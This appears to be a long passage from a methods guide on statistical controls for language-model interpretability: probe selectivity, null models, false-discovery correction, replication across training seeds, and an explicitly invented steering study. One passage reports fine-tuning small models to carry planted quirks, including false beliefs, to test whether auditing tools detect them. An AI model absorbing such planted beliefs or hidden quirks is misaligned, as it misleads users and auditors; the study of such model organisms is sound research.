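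*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts control tasks to interventions. One of its 29 tasks uses sentences that should continue with "he" or "she". The experimenter patches one direction of an activation from a "she" sentence into a "he" sentence and measures how far the model's prediction shifts towards "she". In the control task, the patch has to make the model output "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she", which no mechanism learned in training should do.

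The study compared several ways to find the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises the direction so that the patch makes the model produce the required word as often as possible. Training a probe doesn't use the model's outputs after a patch. The numbers below are changes in log-odds for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over all tasks.

| Source of the direction | Effect | Selectivity (effect beyond the control task) |
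|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has almost three times the effect of the probe but is less selective. Much of its advantage evidently comes from optimising on the output, which lets it push the model towards "dog" nearly as well as towards "she". The random direction has essentially no effect, so comparing DAS with random directions would not have revealed this problem. DAS also found effects in Pythia-1B at the very start of training. An optimiser can connect a real difference between two prompts to an output that it wouldn't normally affect, as with the dormant pathway in subspace patching.

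Selectivity reflects more than how freely a method can fit, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used a random model, so the score also depends on the representation. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing methods on the same model, as in the table.

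### Why shuffling can be too easy a test

Researchers often create arbitrary labels by shuffling the real ones. Shuffling can destroy more than the relationship under test, as Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) show in *PHYSSAE* with neural networks that solve physics equations. They wanted to know whether these networks represent physical quantities, such as how steeply the solution changes at each point in space and time.

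These quantities are smooth, meaning that neighbouring points have similar values. Shuffling the values across points turns a smooth map into noise. A network's activations are also smooth, even with random weights, so they will match almost any smooth map better than they match noise. Every quantity passed the shuffling test by more than five standard deviations, but this provides very little evidence about what the networks had learned.

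Patil and colleagues instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null networks, and required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of the null networks' results. This test is much harder to pass by accident. For the Burgers equation, which describes a simple fluid, a probe on the trained network explained 66% of the variance in the diffusion term, one of the terms the network has to balance. The figure was below 8% for 95% of the null networks. The researchers then wrote down five predictions for three new equations before training any networks on them, and all five were correct.

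Activations at neighbouring positions in a text resemble one another, and the first steps of an argument differ from the last. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. Shuffling across all positions would have broken the link between position and success, and the real probes could then have beaten the shuffled ones just by detecting position. With the stricter control, the real probes still scored higher in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

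### Do trained autoencoders beat random ones?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the analysis tool, not the language model. They trained autoencoders with one part frozen at random values. A frozen decoder gives each feature a random direction, and a frozen encoder makes each feature respond to random patterns in the activations. In a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at least 0.8.

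The table shows results for one type of autoencoder in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as the topic of a text. Causal editing measures whether swapping features changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing related facts.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
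| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Two types of autoencoder, five frozen variants and three layers drawn from two models gave 30 comparisons per measure. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on causal editing. With only three seeds per variant, the 19 non-significant comparisons don't show that the frozen versions were equally good. Chance alone would make only four or five of the 90 tests significant at the 5% level, so training clearly does help.

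Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the random baselines "match" trained autoencoders is true of the best baseline on each measure, but no single baseline in the table matches the trained version on all of them. The match in causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room to learn. When the decoder was fully frozen, the causal editing score in this layer fell to 0.55.

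The narrower conclusion, that a good score doesn't show an autoencoder has found the model's real features, seems right. In artificial data with known features, three of the four types tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The causal editing test also trains a mask that selects which features to swap. With 73,728 features available, training can find a useful combination even among features that mean little individually. Anyone who reports a successful edit should run the same mask search on a frozen autoencoder.

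### Searching many places and reporting the best

A wide search can also produce false discoveries in a trained model, even when some heads matter. Suppose 10 of 1,024 heads matter so much that any test will detect them. Testing each head at the 5% level will also flag about 51 of the other 1,014, so most of the reported heads will be false positives.

| Rule | Heads reported | False positives expected |
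|---|---|---|
| *p* ≤ 0.05 for each head | about 61 | about 51 |
| Bonferroni: *p* ≤ 0.05/1,024 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | about 11 | about 1 |

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, but in real data it will miss heads with weaker effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported heads. The experimenter sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

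*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ *q* × *k* / *m*

and reports the first *k* heads. Here *q* is the acceptable share, such as 10%. This suits an exploratory search, where one wrong head in ten does little harm because a later experiment will test them all again.

Both corrections need many random draws per head, so it often takes less compute to run the entire search on each null model and record the largest effect in any head. The experimenter then ranks the real model's largest effect among these maxima. This accounts for the number of heads because each maximum comes from a search over just as many. With 99 null runs, the p-value can be as low as 1/100 whether the search covers 10 heads or 1,024. The null has to produce effects on a scale comparable to the real model's, so shuffling donors or labels in the trained model usually works better than using random weights.

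#### The best layer looks better than it is

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose that the true effect of patching is 0.5 logits at each of 32 layers, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 32 estimates will on average be 2.07 standard errors too high, or about 0.9 logits. The estimates will peak at one layer even though all the layers have the same effect. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it.

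As with the best of several training runs, the simplest remedy is to measure the chosen layer's effect again on new prompts, where it would average 0.5 in this example. The experimenter can instead choose the layer in advance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* reports best-layer results only as description, and none of its main results depend on a layer chosen after seeing the scores.

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) combined correction with fresh data at each stage. Three Pythia models had to infer a hidden rule from four examples and apply it to a new pair of numbers. Wang studied two families of rules in each model, for six settings in total.

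| Stage | Data per setting | Outcome per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Screen all heads | 192 prompts | 20–30 candidates |
| Test each candidate, with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 200 prompt pairs | 12–23 significant heads |
| Keep those with a large enough effect | Same pairs | 11–15 heads, each labelled as helping or hurting the right answer |
| Remove each group of heads | 500 new prompts | Both groups had the predicted effect on the right answer's lead |

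The screen also included heads with large scores that were not significant. This would be a flaw on its own, but the later stages compensate for it by testing the heads again on different prompts, so a head that passed by chance has to pass again. On the new prompts, removing the harmful heads by setting their output to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across the six settings. Replacing their output with its average gave less consistent results, with changes from −0.2 to +7.4 points.

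Held-out prompts protect against selection only for the kind of prompt they contain, and the held-out prompts here all had the same format. When Wang tested one group of harmful heads on prompts that asked for antonyms, the group supported the right answer.

### More than one explanation can pass

Intervening on the model does not by itself rule out results that would also appear in an untrained network or by chance. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and look for a map between its variables and the model's activations. They then use the map to replace a variable's value on one prompt with its value from another, and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to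 any algorithm if the maps can be arbitrarily complex.

In experiments, randomly initialised language models behaved as the algorithm for the "John and Mary" task predicted in 100% of swaps when the map was flexible enough, even though these models can't do the task. The map had learned to turn each swap into an activation that produced the required answer. A score of 100% with such a flexible map is therefore not evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map may be more informative than the score.

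Beating a null model would rule out the explanation that the method can fit anything, but it doesn't show that the proposed mechanism is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input *X* that is 0 or 1, copies it to two internal nodes *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals *X*.

| Proposed circuit | Output when the other nodes are set to 0 | Predicted output for *X* = 0 if we force *A* to 1 | Predicted output for *X* = 0 if we force *B* to 1 |
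|---|---|---|---|
| *A* only | Always correct | 1 | 0 |
| *B* only | Always correct | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | Always correct | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | – | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits match the network's output on every input, and a random network would be unlikely to do as well. More data of the same kind therefore can't distinguish the three circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice either, because *A* and *B* are equally small and play identical roles. Only forcing the nodes' values distinguishes the circuits, and it rules out all but the one with both nodes.

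We knew which interventions to try here because we built the network. In a language model, backup pathways may become active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal them. If several circuits still fit after every available test, the accurate result is the whole set. Reporting only the one the search happened to return would mislead readers, because the choice among them is arbitrary.

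## Does a layerwise pattern hold in other checkpoints and training runs?

Many findings about language models are claims about layers, such as "patching the landmark has its largest effect in layer 15". To support such a claim, researchers repeat the same intervention at every layer and plot the size of the effect, which gives a layer profile. They then repeat the experiment on other checkpoints to find out whether a peak is specific to one set of weights, but comparisons between "checkpoints" can be of very different kinds.

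| Other checkpoint | What it shares with the original | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier or later snapshot of the same run | Starting weights, order of the data, and all training up to the earlier snapshot | The pattern does not depend on exactly when training stopped |
| A run with another pretraining seed | Architecture, training recipe and source of the data | This recipe tends to produce the pattern |
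| A fine-tuned version | All of pretraining | The pattern survives this further training |
| Another size from the same family | Data and most of the recipe | The pattern does not depend on one particular size |
| Another model family | The general design, and perhaps some of the data | The pattern is common among language models |

The public Pythia models come with 154 snapshots of each run: one before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. An experimenter who tests a claim on all 154 has still tested it on only one run, because each snapshot continues from the weights of the one before. The snapshots can show how a result changes during that run, but not how much it varies between runs. In the variance formula for training runs, *R* therefore stays at 1 regardless of the number of snapshots.

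*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines how Pythia-14M, which has six layers, uses a neighbouring word to interpret an ambiguous noun, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main run, the head that attended most strongly from the noun to the neighbouring word was in layer 3. Across nine runs with other seeds, the strongest head was in layer 3 in about half and in layer 4 in the rest, a difference that more checkpoints of the main run could not have revealed.

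### What changes within one run

Snapshots can still show whether a pattern lasts. An early study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 started copying the right name in "John and Mary" sentences after about 4 billion tokens of training, and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. A head in layer 5 that continued sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in layer 11 acquired more of it. The model's performance stayed about the same.

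The algorithm was more stable than the heads. On the name task, some heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and a last group determines the answer, mainly by copying the other name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect depended on the expected type of head. Once the circuit had formed, that share generally stayed above 50%. This result covers one task and one training run per model size, so it is not evidence that other seeds would use the same algorithm.

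Xu tested a change of data within a run, in which a 124-million-parameter model trained on one collection of web text and then on another. The same five heads met the threshold for induction before and after the change. This was a fairly easy test, because both collections were in English and the second stage was short, at about half a billion tokens. Xu also compared only where the heads attended, not the effect of removing them.

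### Making the claim testable

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five "axes of correspondence" for judging whether two models have the same mechanism. The table applies them to previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| Axis | Testable claim | Result that would count against it |
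|---|---|---|
| Function | Every run has such heads, and removing them impairs induction | A run that performs induction without them |
| Position | The strongest one is in the middle third of the layers | A run in which it is in the first or last third |
| Time of emergence | They appear after about 2 billion tokens | A run in which they appear after 20 billion |
| Relations to other parts | They supply information to induction heads in later layers | A run whose induction heads get this information elsewhere |
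| Region of weight space | Their weights share a particular geometric form | Equally strong heads with weights of another form |

A claim can hold on one axis and fail on another, so "the finding replicated" is too vague. Trott considers function the minimum that two mechanisms must share to count as the same, and probably the only axis on which they must match.

A head's number within its layer is not useful in a claim that covers several training runs, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, does not change the model's output. Head 6 in one run has no special relation to head 6 in another, so the experimenter has to find the heads again in each run by what they do.

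### Similar timing, different layers

Trott tested timing and position on previous-token heads. The study used nine seeds of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 snapshots per run. Each model read sentences from ten English stories, and Trott scored each head by its average attention to the previous token:

score = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] / (*n* − 1)

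Here *A*(*i*, *j*) is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence.

In all four model sizes, the highest score of any head rose sharply at nearly the same point, around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every seed and size explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and peaked higher.

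The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, the strongest heads were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott used another reasonable measure, which compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, but the timing results did not.

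The agreement in timing is less impressive than it looks. There are no snapshots between steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that emerged at step 600 in one run and step 950 in another would look simultaneous. The runs also share a schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the paper that released the extra seeds, reports that the rate rises until about step 2,000. This shared schedule could help to synchronise the runs, and training with a different one would test that.

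Trott measured attention and did not intervene, so the study can't show what the heads contribute to the output. Rivière and Trott intervened, but only on the main runs. In Pythia-14M, they disabled the two heads in layer 3 that seemed to help interpret ambiguous nouns, and compared this with disabling two other heads in the same layer. They scored the model by the share of variance in human judgements of meaning that its activations explained, which was 0.15 at the end of training. Disabling the suspected heads lowered this score by about 0.03 more than disabling the control heads. In Pythia-410M, the difference averaged only 0.001 across layers and was zero in the layer with the best score.

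Xu's results allow a rough comparison across model families. In the table, a relative depth of 0 is the first layer and 1 is the last.

| Model | Layers | Layer of the strongest previous-token head, counting from 0 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 12 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 3 | 0.20 |
| OLMo 1B | 16 | 11 | 0.73 |
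| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |

Every model in the table has a strong previous-token head, but its depth varies a lot. The three Pythia models have it at similar depths and differ from the rest, which suggests that depth depends on the model family. But there is only one run of each model, so we can't distinguish differences between families from differences between seeds.

### Removing one run's heads from another run

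Xu also trained the 51-million-parameter model that learned to repeat a code word six times, with different seeds. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. In each run, a screen based on how varied each head's output became during training selected four to six heads. These were all in layer 0 in the run with seed 42, and all in layers 5 to 7 in the other five runs.

Xu then took the heads picked in one run and removed them from another run's model. The table gives accuracy on the code word for the two runs with published results.

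| Heads removed | Seed 42, step 4,000 | Seed 271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four picked in seed 42 (layer 0) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| The four picked in seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |
| Four other heads from layer 0 | 84.7% | Not reported |
| All 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 | 82.6% | Not reported |

The run with seed 42 relied on layer 0 and hardly used layers 6 and 7 for this task. At step 10,000, removing all 32 heads in those two layers lowered its accuracy only from 99.5% to 94.1%. The run with seed 271 relied on layers 6 and 7 as well as layer 0. Removing four heads from layer 0, or four from layers 6 and 7, roughly halved its accuracy.

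Xu writes in a figure caption that removing another seed's heads has no effect, which contradicts these numbers. Removing seed 271's heads from the seed 42 model had no effect, but removing seed 42's heads from the seed 271 model lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 25.1%, slightly more than removing seed 271's own heads did. The caption is probably wrong, since Xu's main text agrees with the table and describes the asymmetry.

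Xu concludes that both runs use the same four heads in layer 0. This conclusion needs a control with random heads from layer 0, but for seed 271 Xu reports random heads only from layers 6 and 7. The match would also be unlikely if the two runs had independent starting weights, because the head numbers would then be arbitrary and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16.

For the same reason, the heads picked in seed 42 are effectively a random draw of four heads from layer 0 of the seed 271 model, so this row of the table serves as a random control. Removing them did as much damage as removing the target heads. The simplest explanation is that removing almost any four heads from layer 0 impairs recall in this run. But this is only one draw, and it could have included an important head by chance. Removing another 19 random sets of four heads from layer 0 would test this explanation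 much better. The evidence for the heads in layers 6 and 7 is stronger, because removing random heads from those layers had almost no effect.

### How much do pretraining runs differ?

PolyPythias added nine training runs to the existing one for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is shuffled into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

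Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was mostly stable. Runs of the same size reached similar scores, but they often gave different answers to individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Runs that look equivalent on average can therefore still respond differently to the prompts in an intervention experiment.

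Two of the ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model were outliers, with sudden spikes in the training loss and unusually low final scores. Both are among the nine extra seeds, which Trott also used. Results are worth reporting both with and without such runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token probabilities of five runs per size. They averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of runs, which is zero if two runs give every token the same probability:

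divergence = Σ *p*(token) × log [*p*(token) / *q*(token)]

where *p* and *q* are the two runs' probabilities. The runs became more alike between steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they learned to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. All the runs kept improving throughout, so a model can get better at predicting text while becoming less like its siblings.

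The runs' outputs were most similar on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare tokens, their outputs were less similar after training than before it. A layer pattern found with landmarks or unusual names may therefore vary more between runs than one found with pronouns, but Fehlauer and colleagues compared only outputs and did not test this.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) also found a very similar overall internal organisation across four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model. However, that model has only two layers, which leaves little room for a mechanism to change position.

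### The same behaviour from different fine-tuning

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that how alike fine-tuned versions of a model are internally depends heavily on the training method, even though they share their pretraining. They gave two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, including fine-tuning on example conversations, on documents describing the quirk, and on pairs of better and worse answers.

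The researchers tuned the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested how well several interpretability tools could uncover the quirk. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success varied widely between training methods despite the matched behaviour, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk and the base model. When the researchers trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones, the oracle succeeded 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models.

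Reshuffling the training data changed the results very little, but Szablewski and colleagues tried this only with the cake quirk. The tools rarely uncovered that quirk, so the scores were already too low to fall much. Varying the training method is therefore a harder test of general claims about fine-tuned models than reshuffling the data.

Their results don't show whether a layerwise pattern holds across versions. For the oracle and for steering, they report the best score from two or three layers, and two versions with the same score could have different best layers. Testing for a layerwise pattern requires reporting every layer separately.

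### Three ways a layer profile can mislead

#### Smooth curves correlate by default

Each layer adds a limited amount to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and interventions on them tend to have similar effects. Plotted by layer, the effects therefore tend to form a smooth curve, and smooth curves with the same general shape correlate strongly whatever produced them. For example, any two rising straight lines have a correlation of 1.

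The same is true of curves over training. In Trott's study, the curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but those for models of different sizes had a correlation of 0.95. Most of the 0.99 therefore reflects a general rise that all the models share. In PolyPythias, three measures of what probes could read from the activations had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between sizes. These correlations need the same caution.

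It is useful to compare one run's profile for the target behaviour with another run's profile for an unrelated behaviour. If these mismatched profiles correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.99 between the two runs' profiles for the target behaviour is only weak evidence of a shared layer pattern.

#### The same vector is a different push at each layer

Activation vectors usually get longer in later layers. If their typical length is 10 in an early layer and 80 in a late one, a steering vector of length 8 is 80% as long as a typical activation in the early layer but 10% as long in the late one. The early layer may then look more important only because the steering vector was larger relative to the activations there.

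In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured this effect in OLMo-2 1B by adding random noise to the activations and recording how much it took to make a probe fail at recognising morally loaded sentences. Late layers tolerated about 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times as large. Scaling the noise to the size of each layer's activations reduced the ratio to about 2, so most of the apparent difference between layers came from scale.

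To apply a push of the same relative size *c* at every layer, the experimenter can set

α at layer ℓ = *c* × typical activation length at layer ℓ / length of the steering vector

Scaling the added vector to the size of the stream at each layer is usually the better choice for comparing layers, because most models rescale the stream before each layer uses it. But an added vector stays in the stream, so the scaled vector makes a larger direct contribution to the final activation when the experimenter adds it late. A vector of fixed length makes the same direct contribution at every layer. If the peak appears with only one of the two choices, the experimenter should report that.

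#### Some layers react to any push

A layer can also stand out because the model's output is sensitive to any change there. In the experiments on injected thoughts, steered models said "yes" about another model as often as about themselves at many layers, which made those layers poor evidence of detection. The remedy is to measure a control profile, by applying the control interventions at every layer, and subtract it:

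net effect at layer ℓ = target effect at ℓ − average control effect at ℓ

The invented table gives effects in logits for two runs of an eight-layer model.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect, run A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Target effect, run B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Control effect, both runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
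| Net effect, run A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect, run B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

After the control effect is subtracted, the layerwise pattern differs between the two runs. The net effect peaks at layer 2 in run A and layer 7 in run B, and the correlation between the net profiles is −0.29. Before subtraction, both profiles peak at layers 4 and 5, and their correlation is 0.83. The controls have the same peak, so it isn't specific to the target.

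Subtraction works best with logits, as it does for control prompts. It assumes that general disruption and the specific effect add up, which may not hold for strong interventions. The net profile is noisier than the original because it includes the error of both measurements, so each layer needs several control draws. If the controls disrupt the model too little, as random directions often do, some of the general disruption will remain after subtraction.

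### Testing the claim on new runs

Suppose a researcher finds that an intervention has its largest effect at layer 15 of a 32-layer model. That model is the development run. The researcher can use it to choose the prompts, the measure and the intervention, but not to test the claim, because a layer chosen for its large effect looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. Before looking at any other run, the researcher should write down the exact claim and the result that would count as failure.

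To compare models with different numbers of layers, the researcher can convert layer ℓ of *L* into a relative depth:

depth = (ℓ − 1) / (*L* − 1)

On a scale from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, layer 15 of 32 has a depth of 14/31, or 0.45. With a margin of 0.1 either way, the peak should fall in layers 10 to 13 of a 24-layer model, but only in layer 3 of a six-layer model. The margin therefore has to suit the smallest model, where neighbouring layers are 0.2 apart.

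Comparing layers by relative depth also assumes that a mechanism's position scales with the depth of the model. A mechanism that needs a fixed number of earlier steps might instead stay at the same absolute layer in a deeper model. In the three Pythia models Xu studied, the strongest previous-token heads were in layers 3, 5 and 3, which fits either pattern fairly well. The researcher should choose between relative and absolute depth in advance.

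The next step is to repeat the experiment on untouched runs, with the same recipe and no new tuning. Several details need a rule beforehand:

- **Finding the target.** The researcher recomputes the steering vector or identifies the heads again in each run, using separate prompts for this and for the test.
- **Comparing runs at the same stage.** Seed 42 had an accuracy of 98.2% at step 800, while seed 271 had only 52.6% at step 2,000. Comparing them at the same step and at the same accuracy could give different results.
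- **Excluding failed runs.** A run that can't do the task can't show where it does the task. The threshold for excluding a run should depend on its untouched performance, never on its layer profile.
- **Measuring the controls.** Each run needs its own control profile, because a layer can be sensitive in one run and not in another, as layer 0 may have been in Xu's experiment.

The report should include the peak layer of every run and the whole net profile. At each layer, the uncertainty across *R* runs is

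95% interval = mean ± *t* × standard deviation between runs / √*R*

With five runs, *t* is 2.78. If each run has several snapshots, the researcher can first average them within each run, or analyse one snapshot from the same stage of each run.

The peak alone is often unstable. If two layers have nearly equal effects, a different sample of prompts can change which one is higher. Resampling the prompts within each run shows how often each layer has the largest effect, and if the peak layer does so in only 40% of samples, its location is not precise. In Reblitz-Richardson's exploratory analysis of a 7-billion-parameter model, the peak layer similarly changed with the seed used to train the probes.

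Averages across runs can also produce a pattern that appears in no individual run. For the nine small models with their strongest head in layer 3 or layer 4, the average would make both layers look moderately important. In the run with seed 271, the important layers are 0, 6 and 7, so their weighted average would fall near the middle of the network. Plotting each run as a separate thin line avoids this.

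Even perfect agreement supports only a modest general claim when there are few runs. If the peak falls in the predicted range in all *R* new runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all such runs with a peak in that range is 0.05^(1/*R*).

| New runs, all successful | Lower bound on the share of runs that fit the claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 59 | 95% |

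The pattern can also appear to hold by chance. If peaks fell at random, a range of four layers out of 24 would contain the peak in one run in six. It would contain the peak more often if the model is most sensitive to any intervention in those layers. The researcher can check this by counting how often the control profile peaks in the same range.

Most large models have no publicly released second pretraining run, and the largest PolyPythias models have 410 million parameters. Without a second run, a researcher can still test snapshots, fine-tuned versions and other families, and report each comparison separately. Agreement across five families would be stronger evidence than agreement across five snapshots, but neither would show how often another run of the original model would differ.

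If the peak moves to other layers in the new runs, the heads may still do the same job and supply the same later components. In that case, the better claim is about what the heads do and which components they supply, instead of which layers they are in. The researcher formed this revised claim after seeing the new runs, so testing it requires runs that nobody has analysed yet.

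## How can these controls be combined in one study, and at what cost?

A sensible order starts with the controls that need little compute and could invalidate the whole experiment, and ends with those that need other trained models. The steering study below and all its numbers are invented.

### An invented study from start to finish

A researcher has a 32-layer model that sometimes asks a clarifying question before carrying out a request. To test whether adding a certain vector at a middle layer (12 to 21) makes the model ask such questions, the researcher writes 200 pairs of requests. One request in each pair lacks details ("Book a table for Friday") and the other includes them ("Book a table for two at 7 pm on Friday").

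Every prompt offers two options, A and B, one for going ahead and one for asking a question first. The letter for "ask" varies across prompts, so any steering effect that favours one letter cancels out in the average. The outcome is the logit for "ask" minus the logit for "go ahead". The researcher steers only on the complete requests, where the model has little reason to ask a question.

At each layer, the vector is the average difference in activations between the incomplete and complete requests in the first 100 pairs. The researcher scales it to 10% of the typical activation length at that layer.

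The researcher runs the zero-vector control twice on 100 requests, using the batch size planned for the main test. The logits match the untouched model's bit for bit, so the noise floor is zero.

**Layer choice.** Steering on the first 100 pairs has its largest effect at layer 14, where it raises the outcome by 2.6 logits.

**Held-out test.** On the other 100 pairs, steering at layer 14 raises the outcome by 2.2 logits. Some drop is normal for a layer chosen by its score. The researcher also tests 99 control vectors of the same length. Each is the average of the same 100 activation differences with the signs of a random 50 reversed, which mostly cancels what the pairs have in common. The controls raise the outcome by 0.5 logits on average and 1.3 at most, so the target vector ranks first among the 100 vectors, giving a rank p-value of 1/100. Subtracting the target vector lowers the outcome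 by 1.9 logits.

**Control prompts.** The researcher picks 100 other A-or-B choices on which the unsteered model has a similar logit difference. On 50 unrelated choices, such as whether to use metric units, steering changes the logit difference by 0.1. On the other 50, which are about whether to add a warning, steering shifts it by 0.9 towards the warning. The vector therefore seems to make the model somewhat more cautious in general, which could explain up to about two-fifths of the main effect.

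**Sampled answers.** The claim is about behaviour, so the researcher removes the A-or-B format and samples ten full answers to each held-out request. Without steering, 6% of answers contain a question, compared with 31% with the target vector and 9% with the strongest control vector.

Suppose the developer has four more pretraining runs with different seeds. The researcher rebuilds the vector in each and repeats the experiment without further tuning. The vector outperforms every control in all four runs. Its effect peaks at layers 13, 15 and 18 in three runs, but at layer 26 in the fourth.

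The vector worked in all four training runs, so with 95% confidence it would work in at least 47% of such runs. The effect peaked in the middle layers in three of the four runs, which gives a lower bound of only 25% for that claim. Ten of the 32 layers count as middle, so if the peaks fell at random layers, at least three of the four would land in the middle about 9% of the time. The study supports the claim that such a vector makes this model ask more questions. It also gives some evidence that the same method works in other runs, but little evidence that the effect usually peaks in the middle layers.

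### Counting the runs

Testing all 100 vectors at all 32 layers on all 200 pairs would take 640,000 intervention runs. Choosing the layer on half the pairs takes 100 × 32 = 3,200 runs, and testing all 100 vectors at that layer on the other half takes 100 × 100 = 10,000. The total is 13,200 runs, about 1/48 as many.

The smaller design tests the control vectors only at the layer where the target vector did best. It can't show whether layer 14 is sensitive to any perturbation, or whether the controls would have done better at other layers. It also tests the effect on half as many pairs, which makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large.

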